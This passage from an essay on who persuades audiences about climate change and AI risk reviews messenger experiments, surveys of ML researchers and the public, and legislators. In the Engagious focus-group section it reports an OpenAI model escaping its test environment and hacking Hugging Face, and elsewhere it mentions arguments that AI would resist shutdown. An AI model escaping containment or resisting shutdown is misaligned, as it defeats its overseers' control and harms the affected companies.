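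These figures are shaky. About 55 Republicans read each version, and Bolsen and colleagues used a lenient one-sided test of significance, which they applied in whichever direction the result fell. If the source made no difference, about 11 of the 56 results for Republicans would pass this test by chance, and 14 did. The results for Republican leaders look stronger. Five of their 14 passed, all in the direction Bolsen and colleagues had predicted, and chance would produce only one or two in that direction.

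Attributing an appeal to military leaders also strengthened the belief that climate change threatens national security across the whole sample, whichever appeal it was. Most participants had presumably never served, so shared occupation is unlikely to explain the effect. People probably assumed that generals know about security.

### Campaigns that changed the speaker and the message

Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale published the main field test in 2021 (described in The Journalist's Resource). For a month in the summer of 2019, they showed online videos to people in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. The speakers were Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist and evangelical Christian; Ron Keys, a retired Air Force general; Bob Inglis, a former Republican congressman; and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran a centrist think tank. Each made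 the case in his or her own terms, as when Keys talked about military bases already affected by rising seas.

The researchers randomly chose which ZIP codes would receive the videos, and people there saw about seven on average. They then surveyed 1,600 people, half of them from ZIP codes without the videos. Republicans in the areas with videos were more likely to say global warming was real (40%, compared with 33% elsewhere), to think humans caused it (29% vs. 19%), and to expect it to harm future generations (41% vs. 25%). If opinions follow a bell curve, these gaps are about 0.2 to 0.45 standard deviations.

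Each group had about 270 Republicans, so chance alone could move each gap by seven or eight points either way, which is enough to explain the first gap. The uncertainty is probably larger than that, because the researchers assigned whole ZIP codes to groups and neighbours tend to think alike. Goldberg's team did not measure how long the effects lasted.

The experiment shows that these videos worked better than no videos, but not that the speakers' identities mattered, because nobody saw the same scripts read by a Democrat or a stranger. Democrats in the areas with videos were also more likely to accept that global warming is real (93% against 87%) and that humans cause it (85% against 76%), so the videos may have been persuasive whoever the speaker was. The audience was also favourable, since an advertising company had, according to Grist, used statistical models to select conservatives whose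 climate beliefs were already in the middle of the range.

Katharine Hayhoe's lectures to evangelical students are the best-known tests of matching by faith. For *Assessing the Influence of an Educational Presentation on Climate Change Beliefs* (2017), Webb and Katharine's father, Doug Hayhoe, showed 88 students at Houghton College in New York her lecture, either live or recorded. About half were conservatives and Republicans and 63% were evangelicals, according to Skeptical Science. Students in every group moved towards accepting climate science, and it made no difference whether they watched her in person.

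The larger study, *Changing Evangelical Minds on Climate Change* (Hayhoe et al., 2019), used a recording of the lecture at three evangelical colleges in New York, Texas and Canada. At Dallas Baptist University, the most politically conservative of the three, the share of students who thought global warming was happening rose from 51% to 87% (Physics World, *Evangelical source changes evangelical minds on climate*, 2019). The researchers questioned those students again a month later, the longest follow-up among these tests of matched speakers, and found that most of the gains had lasted.

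Some students saw a version without the Christian perspective, and it worked as well on everything except a question about Christian responsibility. This study kept the speaker and changed the words, the reverse of Bolsen's design, and its results suggest that the religious framing contributed little. The rest of the effect could come from Hayhoe's faith, her skill as a lecturer, the college's endorsement or the facts themselves, which many students may have been hearing properly for the first time.

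Doug Hayhoe favours the college's endorsement as the explanation. He suggests that an equally gifted scientist not known to be an evangelical might do just as well if an evangelical church or university hosted the talk. That is plausible, but no group heard such a speaker. Also, no group answered the questions twice without a lecture, and students who have just watched one can guess which answers their teachers hope to see.

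### Null results and a large comparison of messages

Other studies, by Baldwin and Lammers in 2016 and Kim and colleagues in 2021, did not find that conservatives respond better to environmental messages from fellow conservatives. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* reports that a 2025 experiment by Gligorić, Van Kleef and Rutjens tested messages tailored to American conservatives and did not change their trust in scientists. The experiment was a registered report, which means that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data, so a null result could not prevent publication.

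Some climate messages have backfired. Zhou (2016) found that Republicans who read appeals for climate action became more opposed to government action than those who read none. The effects were two to three times as large among the third who were most interested in politics. In *Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Palm, Bolsen and Kingsland tested 1,915 people and found that recommending changes in personal behaviour made them less willing to act, whether or not the advice was attributed to a climate scientist.

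*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of how much any short climate message can do. The researchers first reran three well-known approaches on 3,216 people and found little sign that they worked. In another registered report, they then compared the ten most-cited approaches on 13,544 Americans. Six of the ten shifted several attitudes by one to four percentage points. Effects were about the same in both parties, although some of the theories behind the messages predict that a message made for one side will mainly move that side. No message increased donations to environmental causes.

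Voelkel and colleagues compared persuasion strategies, so their results do not estimate the effect of changing who delivers the same message. The results still make large messenger effects look doubtful, since Goldberg's gaps of seven to 16 points are several times as large as the effects in their study. Goldberg's participants saw about seven videos, which may explain some of the difference, but large effects in small studies are often partly due to chance.

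Across experiments that held the wording constant, an identity-matched speaker had an advantage of perhaps 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations over an anonymous or rival speaker, and a smaller advantage over a neutral expert. Laboratory studies of in-group and out-group dissenters give a similar estimate, and publication bias probably inflates both.

### How partisan AI risk has become

Party identity accounts for much of the effect in the climate experiments, so whether the parties also divide over AI matters. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup's poll showed a 54-point gap between the parties on the causes of global warming. Pew's question covers jobs and chatbots as well as catastrophe, so it shows only that general concern about AI was not concentrated in one party.

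Politicians had not divided by party either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws. That September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed that the government evaluate the most advanced systems for risks such as loss of control. A month later Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, a senior adviser to Barack Obama and Joe Biden, both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

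On the other side were David Sacks and Pete Hegseth, the two Trump officials who attacked Anthropic. By late 2026, AI divided Republicans from one another at least as much as it divided them from Democrats. That could change if one party adopts the warnings about AI as its own, because the other may then turn against them. The Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* blames the partisan divide over climate partly on signals from prominent liberals, which led conservatives to see it as a liberal cause.

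For now, being a Republican should help a speaker less on AI than on climate, because a Republican senator who calls AI dangerous contradicts no party position and so surprises few people and loses little. Campaigners can still keep the question from becoming partisan by presenting speakers from both parties together, which is easier before the parties divide on it.

### Consensus messengers and expert dissenters

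A Republican who accepts climate science is an in-group dissenter to other Republicans, as Bengio is to other ML researchers when he warns of catastrophe. The Republican disagrees with much of his party but agrees with nearly all the experts, so his listeners need only believe that he is reporting the science honestly. Because Bengio disagrees with many of the experts, his listeners have to believe that his judgement is better than that of colleagues with the same training.

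More than 97% of climate scientists agree that the planet is warming, largely because of human activity. There is no comparable consensus about AI. Katja Grace led a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A speaker can use those figures to show that the worry is common in the field, but not that the field has reached a conclusion.

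*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) reports an experiment in which 10,527 people learned how many scientists accept human-caused climate change. Their estimates of scientific agreement improved by 0.47 standard deviations, but their own belief in climate change rose only slightly. A survey showing divided opinion among ML researchers would presumably change the public's beliefs about AI even less.

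The audiences differ in what they already know. Many of the students in Texas had probably never sat through a full lecture on climate science, so Hayhoe could change their views a great deal in an hour. ML researchers work on AI systems themselves, and since 2023 most have encountered the main arguments about catastrophe. One talk from a respected colleague is unlikely to change their views as much as Hayhoe's seems to have changed the students'.

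When Hinton speaks to voters, he is more like the climate scientists in these experiments than the Republican politicians, because he brings expertise but no shared party or faith. In Benegal and Scruggs's study, the scientists' correction moved readers moderately. In Bolsen and colleagues' study, naming scientists as the source usually made no difference, but it weakened the appeal about migration and war, perhaps because readers thought the scientists were speaking outside their subject. If so, Hinton has a reason to speak about what AI systems can do and leave arguments about the economy or defence to others.

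### Climate findings that may carry over to AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI warnings is that Republican leaders changed what Republicans thought about the politics behind climate research more than what they thought about the climate, at least with the appeal about migration and war. If ML researchers behave similarly, a warning from Bengio might convince some of them that worry about catastrophe is not just an effective altruist project, without changing their own estimate of the danger. That would still be useful, since people who no longer suspect a speaker's motives may listen to the next argument.

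The difference between rivals and neutral outsiders should also apply to warnings about AI. Democratic leaders made Republicans more suspicious, while a scientific panel did nearly as well as Republicans in Benegal and Scruggs's pilot. Rationalists may therefore persuade ML researchers less if the researchers see them as opponents rather than strangers. Physicists and nuclear safety specialists are also outsiders, but they have no quarrel with the field.

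Doug Hayhoe's idea about hosts suggests an easy remedy. If a machine learning conference or a university department invited Yudkowsky to speak, its endorsement might reassure people put off by his background. Researchers could test this by having the same outsider give the same talk at several universities, with a university laboratory named as host at some and an effective altruist group at others.

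People may be influenced more by what they think their own group believes than by any one speaker. Cole, Ehret and colleagues (2022) asked 887 Democrats and Republicans how highly they ranked climate policy. The strongest predictor was how highly they thought their own party ranked it, which mattered more than whether they believed in climate change. Their impression of the other party's priorities had no predictive value. People may project their own priorities onto their party, so this does not prove that party norms shaped their views. But if group norms do have this effect among ML researchers, a credible survey of colleagues could persuade them more than a famous dissenter, whom they may admire but still see as an exception.

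The request should matter at least as much as the person making it, as the leniency contract also implies. The people in Palm and colleagues' experiment resisted advice to change their own behaviour whatever its source, and ML researchers may likewise resist a call to quit their jobs, even from a colleague.

Matched messengers can also lose the group membership that makes them useful. Inglis lost a Republican primary in 2010 after advocating action on climate change, although he had also angered conservatives by voting for the 2008 bank bailout. New America's *Climate Care* reports that Richard Cizik, a senior official of the National Association of Evangelicals, had to resign after leading an effort to get prominent ministers to sign a letter on climate change. He resigned days after speaking sympathetically on the radio about same-sex civil unions, so climate was at most part of the reason.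 But many ministers did back away from the letter, and *Climate Care* concludes that doubt about global warming became a firmer part of evangelical identity.

If machine learning researchers reacted similarly, disbelief in catastrophe would become a mark of a serious researcher, and a doctoral student looking for a first job could hardly risk disagreeing.

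## Who counts as an insider for researchers, legislators and the public

In climate campaigns, the identity that matters is usually political party. Warnings about AI reach several audiences, and each may have a different idea of who is an insider. An ML researcher probably sees Bengio as a colleague and Yudkowsky as an outsider. An engineer at an AI company may work beside people from the rationalist community and think of Bengio as a distant professor. A voter may see both men as AI experts and be wary only of people who sell AI products.

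### The texts ML researchers preferred

Vael Gates and Collin Burns, who both supported work on AI safety, published a pilot study in December 2022. They gave 28 ML researchers with papers at leading conferences eight short introductions to AI safety, some written and some on video. The researchers all went through them in the same order and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

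The researchers most liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, an ML professor at Berkeley, on how AI systems can change in kind as they grow. They ranked Gates's own talk about interviews with ML researchers next, along with an essay by Sam Bowman urging fellow natural language processing researchers to engage with safety. Pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell followed. The researchers least liked an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy and whose pieces effective altruists tend to admire.

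Gates and Burns concluded that material popular with effective altruists may not work on ML researchers, who prefer technical texts aimed at them and mostly written by their peers. In their comments, participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and that they disliked philosophical argument, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

The ranking does not simply follow the speakers' standing in the field. Russell is the most eminent of the eight, yet he ranked below Gates, who is not an AI researcher. Participants found Cotra's essay about as informative as Russell's but agreed with it less. Gates's talk may have done well because it reported what ML researchers think. If so, an outsider can gain some of a group's authority by describing its members' views. Participants also knew that Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid them, but Gates doubts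 that this mattered much, because they criticised the readings freely.

People who discussed the results online raised a more basic objection. One pointed out that an article with nothing to say about AI risk could have won, since nobody measured whether the readings changed anyone's view of it. Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers intend, and make no explicit claim about human extinction, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue for the danger most directly. Another commenter guessed that a typical researcher would finish Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, but that someone who watched Gates's talk would at least come away knowing the main arguments.

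This seriously weakens the pilot as evidence about persuasion. But mildness can't be the whole explanation, because Bowman and Russell also argue for concern and did better than Cotra and Carlsmith. Bowman's essay is the pilot's closest example of an in-group dissenter addressing his own group.

The speaker, the style and the strength of the claim all varied together, so we can't tell from the ranking which mattered. One commenter proposed swapping the authors' names, so that Cotra's essay would appear to come from a well-known ML researcher. Gates agreed that standing in the field was probably important, but did not expect to have the money, time or access to researchers for such a test.

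### Whether fitting the message is propaganda

The same discussion turned to whether people should tailor their warnings at all. One participant suggested starting with uncontroversial ideas that fit what researchers already believe, so that researchers might be more receptive to arguments about extinction months later, and likened this to a type of propaganda. Another participant was alarmed and replied that people should choose arguments because they are true, not because they convince. A technique that works just as well for false claims does not protect listeners from believing them.

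The first participant answered that he had never proposed saying anything untrue, and that he would accept the same treatment from someone trying to talk him out of his worry. He argued that drawing people's attention to a topic leaves them freer to disagree than pushing them to a conclusion does. He also withdrew the comparison with propaganda.

When an ML researcher is asked to present a technical argument, the audience can still check it. Withholding the claim about extinction until listeners seem ready for it is harder to defend, because they cannot weigh a conclusion they don't know the speaker holds. It is also risky, because a researcher who later learns what the speaker believed may suspect that the next colleague who raises a modest safety concern is also withholding a stronger view.

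### Gates's interviews

The talk in the pilot drew on 97 interviews that Gates held in February and March 2022, nearly all with people who had submitted papers to two major conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Interviewees were split on both.

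Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. An interviewer from outside the field therefore seems to have had some delayed influence on its members, over a much longer period than most laboratory experiments cover.

But Gates had no comparison group, and the figures are self-reported. A "lasting effect" may also be in either direction, since someone who became surer that the danger is imaginary could report one. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 said yes, but Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated. The format may have mattered more than the interviewer's background, because in a private conversation people can raise their own objections and get answers.

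The analysis of the interviews suggests that a technically strong AI researcher may be the best person to talk to people who think advanced AI will never exist. These skeptics' doubts concern the limits of present systems, which such a researcher can discuss in detail. This is a reason to choose someone for their technical competence, whether or not the listener sees them as an insider.

### What surveys of researchers measure

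Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to an experiment on speakers. He emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in ML and received 111 replies. He then gave each respondent one of four readings at random:

- an essay by Russell on the dangers of advanced AI
- an essay by Bill Joy, a software pioneer, that warns mainly about other technologies
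- an emotional scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee
- a magazine article about AI that did not mention extinction

Respondents found Russell's essay the most convincing, but none of the readings changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. About 87 people got far enough to read one, or about 22 for each. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only gaps of at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is larger than the advantage earlier experiments suggest insiders have. The texts also differed in many ways besides who wrote them.

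Field found two clusters of respondents, one that saw future AI as a tool people can always switch off and another that saw it as an agent that might resist. The first cluster knew less about the AI safety literature. Only 21% of all respondents knew much about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

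The correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of -0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field's list of concepts also included "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Knowing the term shows that someone has spent time with the outside safety community's writings, so Field may have partly measured existing ties to that community.

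ML researchers can learn what their colleagues think from such surveys, but the results depend heavily on the question. Katja Grace's survey found that many researchers see a real chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Only about 3% named existential risk, while 4% named the alignment or control of AI, 5% hype and 11% malicious use.

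The two results are compatible, because a researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about fake news this year. But a sceptic can quote one survey and a campaigner the other, each claiming to report what the field thinks.

Researchers also judge who wrote a survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in Grace's survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of its questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. A survey can show people what their own group believes, but some will discount it if they think outsiders wrote the questions.

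### Staff of AI companies

Employees of AI companies could think of themselves as ML researchers, members of a company or part of a movement. Some, like Daniel Kokotajlo, joined because they were already worried about AI, so their colleagues may see a rationalist as a teammate. Staff who sign letters alongside employees of rival companies seem to be acting as members of a profession. A warning from a competitor's chief executive probably makes staff think of themselves as employees of their own company.

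Field's survey provides limited evidence about people working in industry. The figures are average agreement on a scale from 1 to 5 before the readings.

| Statement | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 3.09 | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
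| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Industry staff were somewhat more sceptical of catastrophe than academics, but less inclined to call safety work a waste of time. They may see it as the testing and fixing that any product needs. If so, a colleague who proposes a better test will seem like an insider even to those who reject her view of the danger.

Only 18 respondents worked in industry, however, and the 36% of them who wanted AI to surpass the best human scientists as soon as possible appear to be just five people. Karanam reports that researchers in industry and academia were equally likely to name existential risk as their main worry, which suggests that working for a company has little effect on that. Neither survey separates the companies building the most powerful systems from the many other firms that employ ML engineers.

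### Whom the public trusts on AI

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025. As in Pew's poll, the parties hardly differed, with about 49% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 47% of Republicans rating AI in the top two categories of risk to society. Age divided people more, with 57% of those aged 18 to 25 giving such a rating, compared with 44% of those over 65. Trust in science also divided people more than party did. Among people with little regard for the authority of science, 53% saw a high risk, compared with 48% of those with great regard for it, which is awkward for anyone who relies on expert warnings.

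Polls suggest that the public mainly distinguishes universities from companies. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the 2023 pause letter. Respondents most trusted AI researchers at universities for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at nonprofits and independent technology journalists. According to the institute's summary, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 69% chose researchers or international bodies, and far fewer chose companies or their leaders.

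Yudkowsky helped found a nonprofit institute, so a respondent who trusts "AI researchers at non-profits" might well trust its staff. Karanam, who has read thousands of researchers' comments about AI, refers to the author of a recent book on extinction, apparently Yudkowsky, as a prominent AI researcher. If people who study the field define "AI researcher" that loosely, voters are unlikely to define it more strictly.

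One in five people in the Bryson Gillette poll trusted nobody on the list. The share was 30% among those most concerned about AI's long-term effects, so some of the people most interested in warnings are the least willing to trust any messenger. The poll's sponsor also has a cause to promote, and people who say they trust professors won't necessarily be persuaded by one.

Other evidence also shows that the public distrusts the industry. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. CARMA, a media-analysis firm, reports that chief executives made up almost half of the commentators in coverage of AI but were among the least trusted sources, while academics were the most trusted. Voters may therefore see a company scientist who warns of catastrophe as part of the industry, even if ML researchers regard her highly.

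The public also has reservations about university scientists who work on AI. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative*, which used an American panel from 2023 to 2025, reports that people saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believed AI scientists' work has unintended consequences. Some listeners might hear a warning from Hinton as an admission, which would help him persuade them, while others might wonder why they should trust the people who caused the problem.

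### How few people have heard of effective altruism

A movement's bad reputation can hurt its members only among people who know of the movement. Rethink Priorities' *Wave 2 of Pulse* surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025, and about 12% said they had heard of effective altruism. But people often claim to recognise phrases they have never seen. In the same series of surveys, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. The researchers therefore asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words, and estimated from the answers that only 1% to 2% knew what it was, or about 1% on a stricter standard.

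*Pulse 2024*, the previous wave, found that 64% of people who had never heard of the movement liked its core ideas and 9% disliked them. Among the few who met the strict standard, 51% were positive and 38% negative. If they were again about 1% of the sample, there were around 50 of them. Of the movement's leading figures and organisations, only those famous for other reasons, such as OpenAI and the writer Sam Harris, reached 10% recognition.

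Most voters don't know what effective altruism is, so they can't hold it against a speaker unless somebody tells them about it and argues that it is bad, as some critics of the movement try to do. ML researchers, journalists and congressional staff are much more likely to know about it, so the stigma might weaken an effective altruist at an ML conference but would hardly affect her on local television.

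### Changing the speaker, the message or the evidence

Few experiments on AI warnings vary the speaker. In an online experiment on messages about AI's effect on the environment, attributing the message to a scientist rather than a journalist made very little difference. That subject is very different from extinction, and neither speaker shared a group with the audience.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups whose members recorded their reactions as they listened. In July 2026 the consultancy told conservatives and liberals that they should worry about AI catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run companies that build AI, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Musk had campaigned for Donald Trump in 2024, which might have been expected to help with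 conservatives, but the script also named the two other executives.

In August Engagious replaced the executives with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the change made the message considerably more persuasive, and people stopped dismissing warnings about future dangers as fearmongering.

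This suggests that a concrete event can work better than a list of worried executives, and that listeners don't need to trust the speaker's motives to be alarmed by something that happened. However, Engagious gives no sample sizes, and it rewrote other parts of the script between rounds. The new version also acknowledged that the danger sounds like a Hollywood film, which may have disarmed some listeners.

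An audience's views can also change substantially after hearing the outside community's case. In March 2026, Harvard hosted a talk and discussion about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

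People who go to such an event are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% shows, and nobody surveyed a comparison group. Those who already knew more about the subject changed their views less. That may be because they began closer to the book's view, but it is also a reason not to expect ML researchers to shift as much. The result still shows that a message from well outside the field can change the views of an educated audience, at least when Harvard hosts the event.

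The public may care more about what a warning is about than who gives it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) calls the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement the most successful attempt to draw public attention to extinction risk, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings have mobilised people. The Centre for Future Generations tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest.

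Some campaigners now look for messengers who already have followings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship for online creators that required them to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society. One had recently switched from making videos about books. Her followers may well see her, unlike a computer scientist, as one of them. If they learn about the 60% rule, though, they may suspect it explains her new interest in AI.

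Campaigners have also suggested that warnings about AI reach too few people because the best-known messengers are white men with technical backgrounds. Surveys give little support to this idea, at least for gender. American women support a pause in AI development more than men do, although most of the famous people calling for one are men.

### Audiences outside the United States

British evidence resembles the American message tests. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a preregistered trial from March 2026 in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. Reading about extinction made them least willing to act, with a score of 14 out of 100. The month before, PauseAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction, had held its largest protest ever in London, with about 300 people. The trial varied the harm but not the speaker,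 so it can't show whether a British scientist would persuade a British audience better than an American executive would.

Nationality may matter more outside the United States, because most of the companies and many of the campaigners are American. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), people in Southeast Asia are among the most optimistic about AI in the world. An American who tells Malaysians that their hopes are dangerous is a foreign critic, whether he trained in machine learning or philosophy. The Australian experiments on criticism suggest that a local speaker would meet less resistance.

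### Legislators

Legislators belong to a party, represent a place and often sit on a committee with its own concerns. Any of these affiliations could determine whether they see someone warning about AI as an insider, and Hinton shares none of them. A senator's party colleagues, or a company that employs people in her state, are closer to being insiders.

Surveys have measured officials' views on AI without varying who tells them about it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) compares answers from 2022 and 2023. Officials were both hopeful and worried, and their approval of AI depended heavily on its use. A warning about a particular use, such as policing or hospital care, might therefore reach them more easily than one about AI as a whole.

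National security professionals may be suitable messengers for legislators who care most about defence. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey of such professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals or admirals. Most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuing global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, which might make a sceptical legislator cautious about it. But a retired general who shares the respondents' view can speak to the armed services committee as an insider. In Bolsen and colleagues' experiment, naming military leaders strengthened the belief that climate change threatens national security.

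An effective altruist's background matters more to legislators than to voters, because opponents of regulation can tell legislators about it. Staff who draft bills may also already know the movement and its funders. Researchers could measure the effect by sending legislative offices the same briefing under the name of a university laboratory, an effective altruist nonprofit or an AI company, and comparing how often each gets a meeting.

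Persuaded legislators then have to persuade their constituents. *AI at a Crossroads as Distrust Rises Ahead of 2026 Elections* cites a survey by the communications firm Edelman in which only a quarter of participants saw American government leaders and regulators as trusted voices on AI. A senator who wants voters to take the danger seriously would probably do better to quote a university researcher than to rely on her own authority.

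## Separating shared identity from expertise

A university researcher might persuade voters because she knows the subject, because people respect universities, or because voters think she is more like them than an executive is. Warnings inside machine learning raise the same difficulty. An ML researcher who warns her colleagues about catastrophe shares their identity, understands the technology, often has high status among them and usually writes the way they do. If her colleagues change their minds, any of these could be the reason, a problem psychologists call a confound.

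### Four reasons to believe a colleague

Suppose an airline captain warns other pilots that tired crews are making dangerous mistakes. The pilots may listen because she is a pilot, because she understands what fatigue does to people, because she is the most respected captain at the airline, or because she writes about duty rosters and landing reports as pilots do. To find out which of these matters, researchers need to compare speakers who have some of these advantages and lack others. For example, they could compare an outside expert, such as a sleep scientist who has never flown, with an insider who lacks relevant expertise, such as a pilot who has never studied fatigue.

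| Why the captain persuades pilots | What to expect of the sleep scientist | What to expect of the pilot who has not studied fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared identity**: they count her as one of themselves | She persuades few | He persuades about as many as the captain |
| **Expertise**: she knows things that bear on the question | She persuades as many as the captain, or more | He persuades few, if the others notice what he lacks |
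| **Status**: she has rank and a reputation | It depends on how eminent she is | It depends on his rank |
| **Style**: she writes as they do | She persuades them if she learns to write like a pilot | He persuades about as many as the captain |

In AI, the outside expert might be a risk analyst who has studied AI accidents for ten years, and the insider without relevant expertise might be an ML researcher who works on image compression. Yudkowsky is harder to place. His supporters consider him an outside expert, while many ML researchers would call him an outsider without expertise. The two sides disagree about what counts as expertise here, so an experimenter cannot simply look up whether he has it.

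Style is also hard to separate from identity. Turner and his colleagues claimed that people find an argument better when it is typical of their group. If so, the ML researchers in Gates and Burns's pilot who preferred technical texts by their peers may have been responding to who wrote the texts, to the kind of argument, or to both.

### Credibility ratings

Clark and Maass tried to separate group membership from credibility in their 1988 study of abortion. Participants rated in-group minorities as more credible than out-group ones, and the more credible they found a minority, the further they moved towards its position. But in-group minorities still had more influence after the researchers controlled for credibility statistically, in effect comparing people who gave similar ratings.

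This suggests that group membership has an effect that credibility does not explain. When an out-group minority argued against abortion, participants privately became more favourable to it. A speaker who merely seems ignorant should leave people's opinions unchanged, so this shift suggests that participants wanted to distance themselves from the group.

Controlling for credibility ratings removes only part of credibility's effect, because the ratings measure it imperfectly. Suppose the in-group advantage is 0.5 standard deviations and works entirely through credibility, and that 70% of the variation in ratings reflects what people really think of the speaker and the rest is noise. The control would then leave an advantage of 0.15 standard deviations that looks as though it comes from group membership alone. Participants may also have rated the speaker as more credible because they had been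 persuaded. And credibility usually covers both knowledge and honesty, so the result doesn't isolate expertise.

### Who gets a careful reading

Shared identity might persuade people by getting them to read an argument carefully. Mackie, Worth and Asuncion (1990), in *Processing of Persuasive In-Group Messages*, gave students strong or weak arguments that supposedly came from a student at their own university or at another one. When the subject mattered to their group, strong arguments from a student at their own university changed their minds, but weak ones did not. Arguments from the outsider had little effect, whether strong or weak. When the subject did not matter to their group, students accepted the position of the student from their own university regardless of how strong the arguments were.

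A student at one university is no more expert than a student at another, so comparing the two comes closer to showing an effect of identity by itself. But a fellow student may know more than an outsider about issues that affect his own university, and those were the issues on which people read his message carefully.

The result is also in some tension with the leniency contract. Crano expects people to judge their own dissenters' arguments leniently, but Mackie and her colleagues found that readers responded to a fellow group member's arguments only when they were good. Both could be right if people think critically about the arguments but stay polite when they discuss them.

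Expertise seems to matter most to people with little at stake. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave undergraduates a case for requiring students to pass a comprehensive examination before graduating. Some believed the rule might start the following year, and others believed it was ten years away. The case contained either strong or weak arguments and was attributed to either a high school class or a commission led by a Princeton professor. Students who might have to take the examination responded mainly to the strength of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source's expertise.

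ML researchers have their work at stake, so they should respond mainly to arguments, as Chaiken's highly involved readers did. But Mackie's evidence suggests they may examine only the arguments that come from colleagues. Being an outsider would then hurt someone with a strong case much more than someone with a weak one. That may be why good arguments did not help the critical outsiders in Esposo, Hornsey and Spoor's experiments.

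### Deciding who is an expert

These experiments treat a speaker's expertise as something the audience can see. But Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011) found in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* that people's values affect whom they see as an expert.

They asked Americans to imagine that a friend was planning to read a book on climate change, nuclear waste or the carrying of concealed handguns. The book's author was a fictional professor with a doctorate from a leading university and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. His credentials were the same for everyone, but some participants read an extract in which he called the risk high and others one in which he called it low. Participants then said whether he was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert on the subject.

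The answers depended heavily on whether his conclusion suited the reader's values. People who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom tended to see him as an expert on climate change when he doubted the danger, while people who favoured equality and collective responsibility tended to do so when he stressed it. People with opposing values also disagreed about what most scientists believe. Kahan and colleagues suggest this is because people notice and remember the experts who agree with them. Likewise, when ML researchers think of their field's leading figures, a sceptical researcher may recall LeCun and a worried one may recall Hinton.

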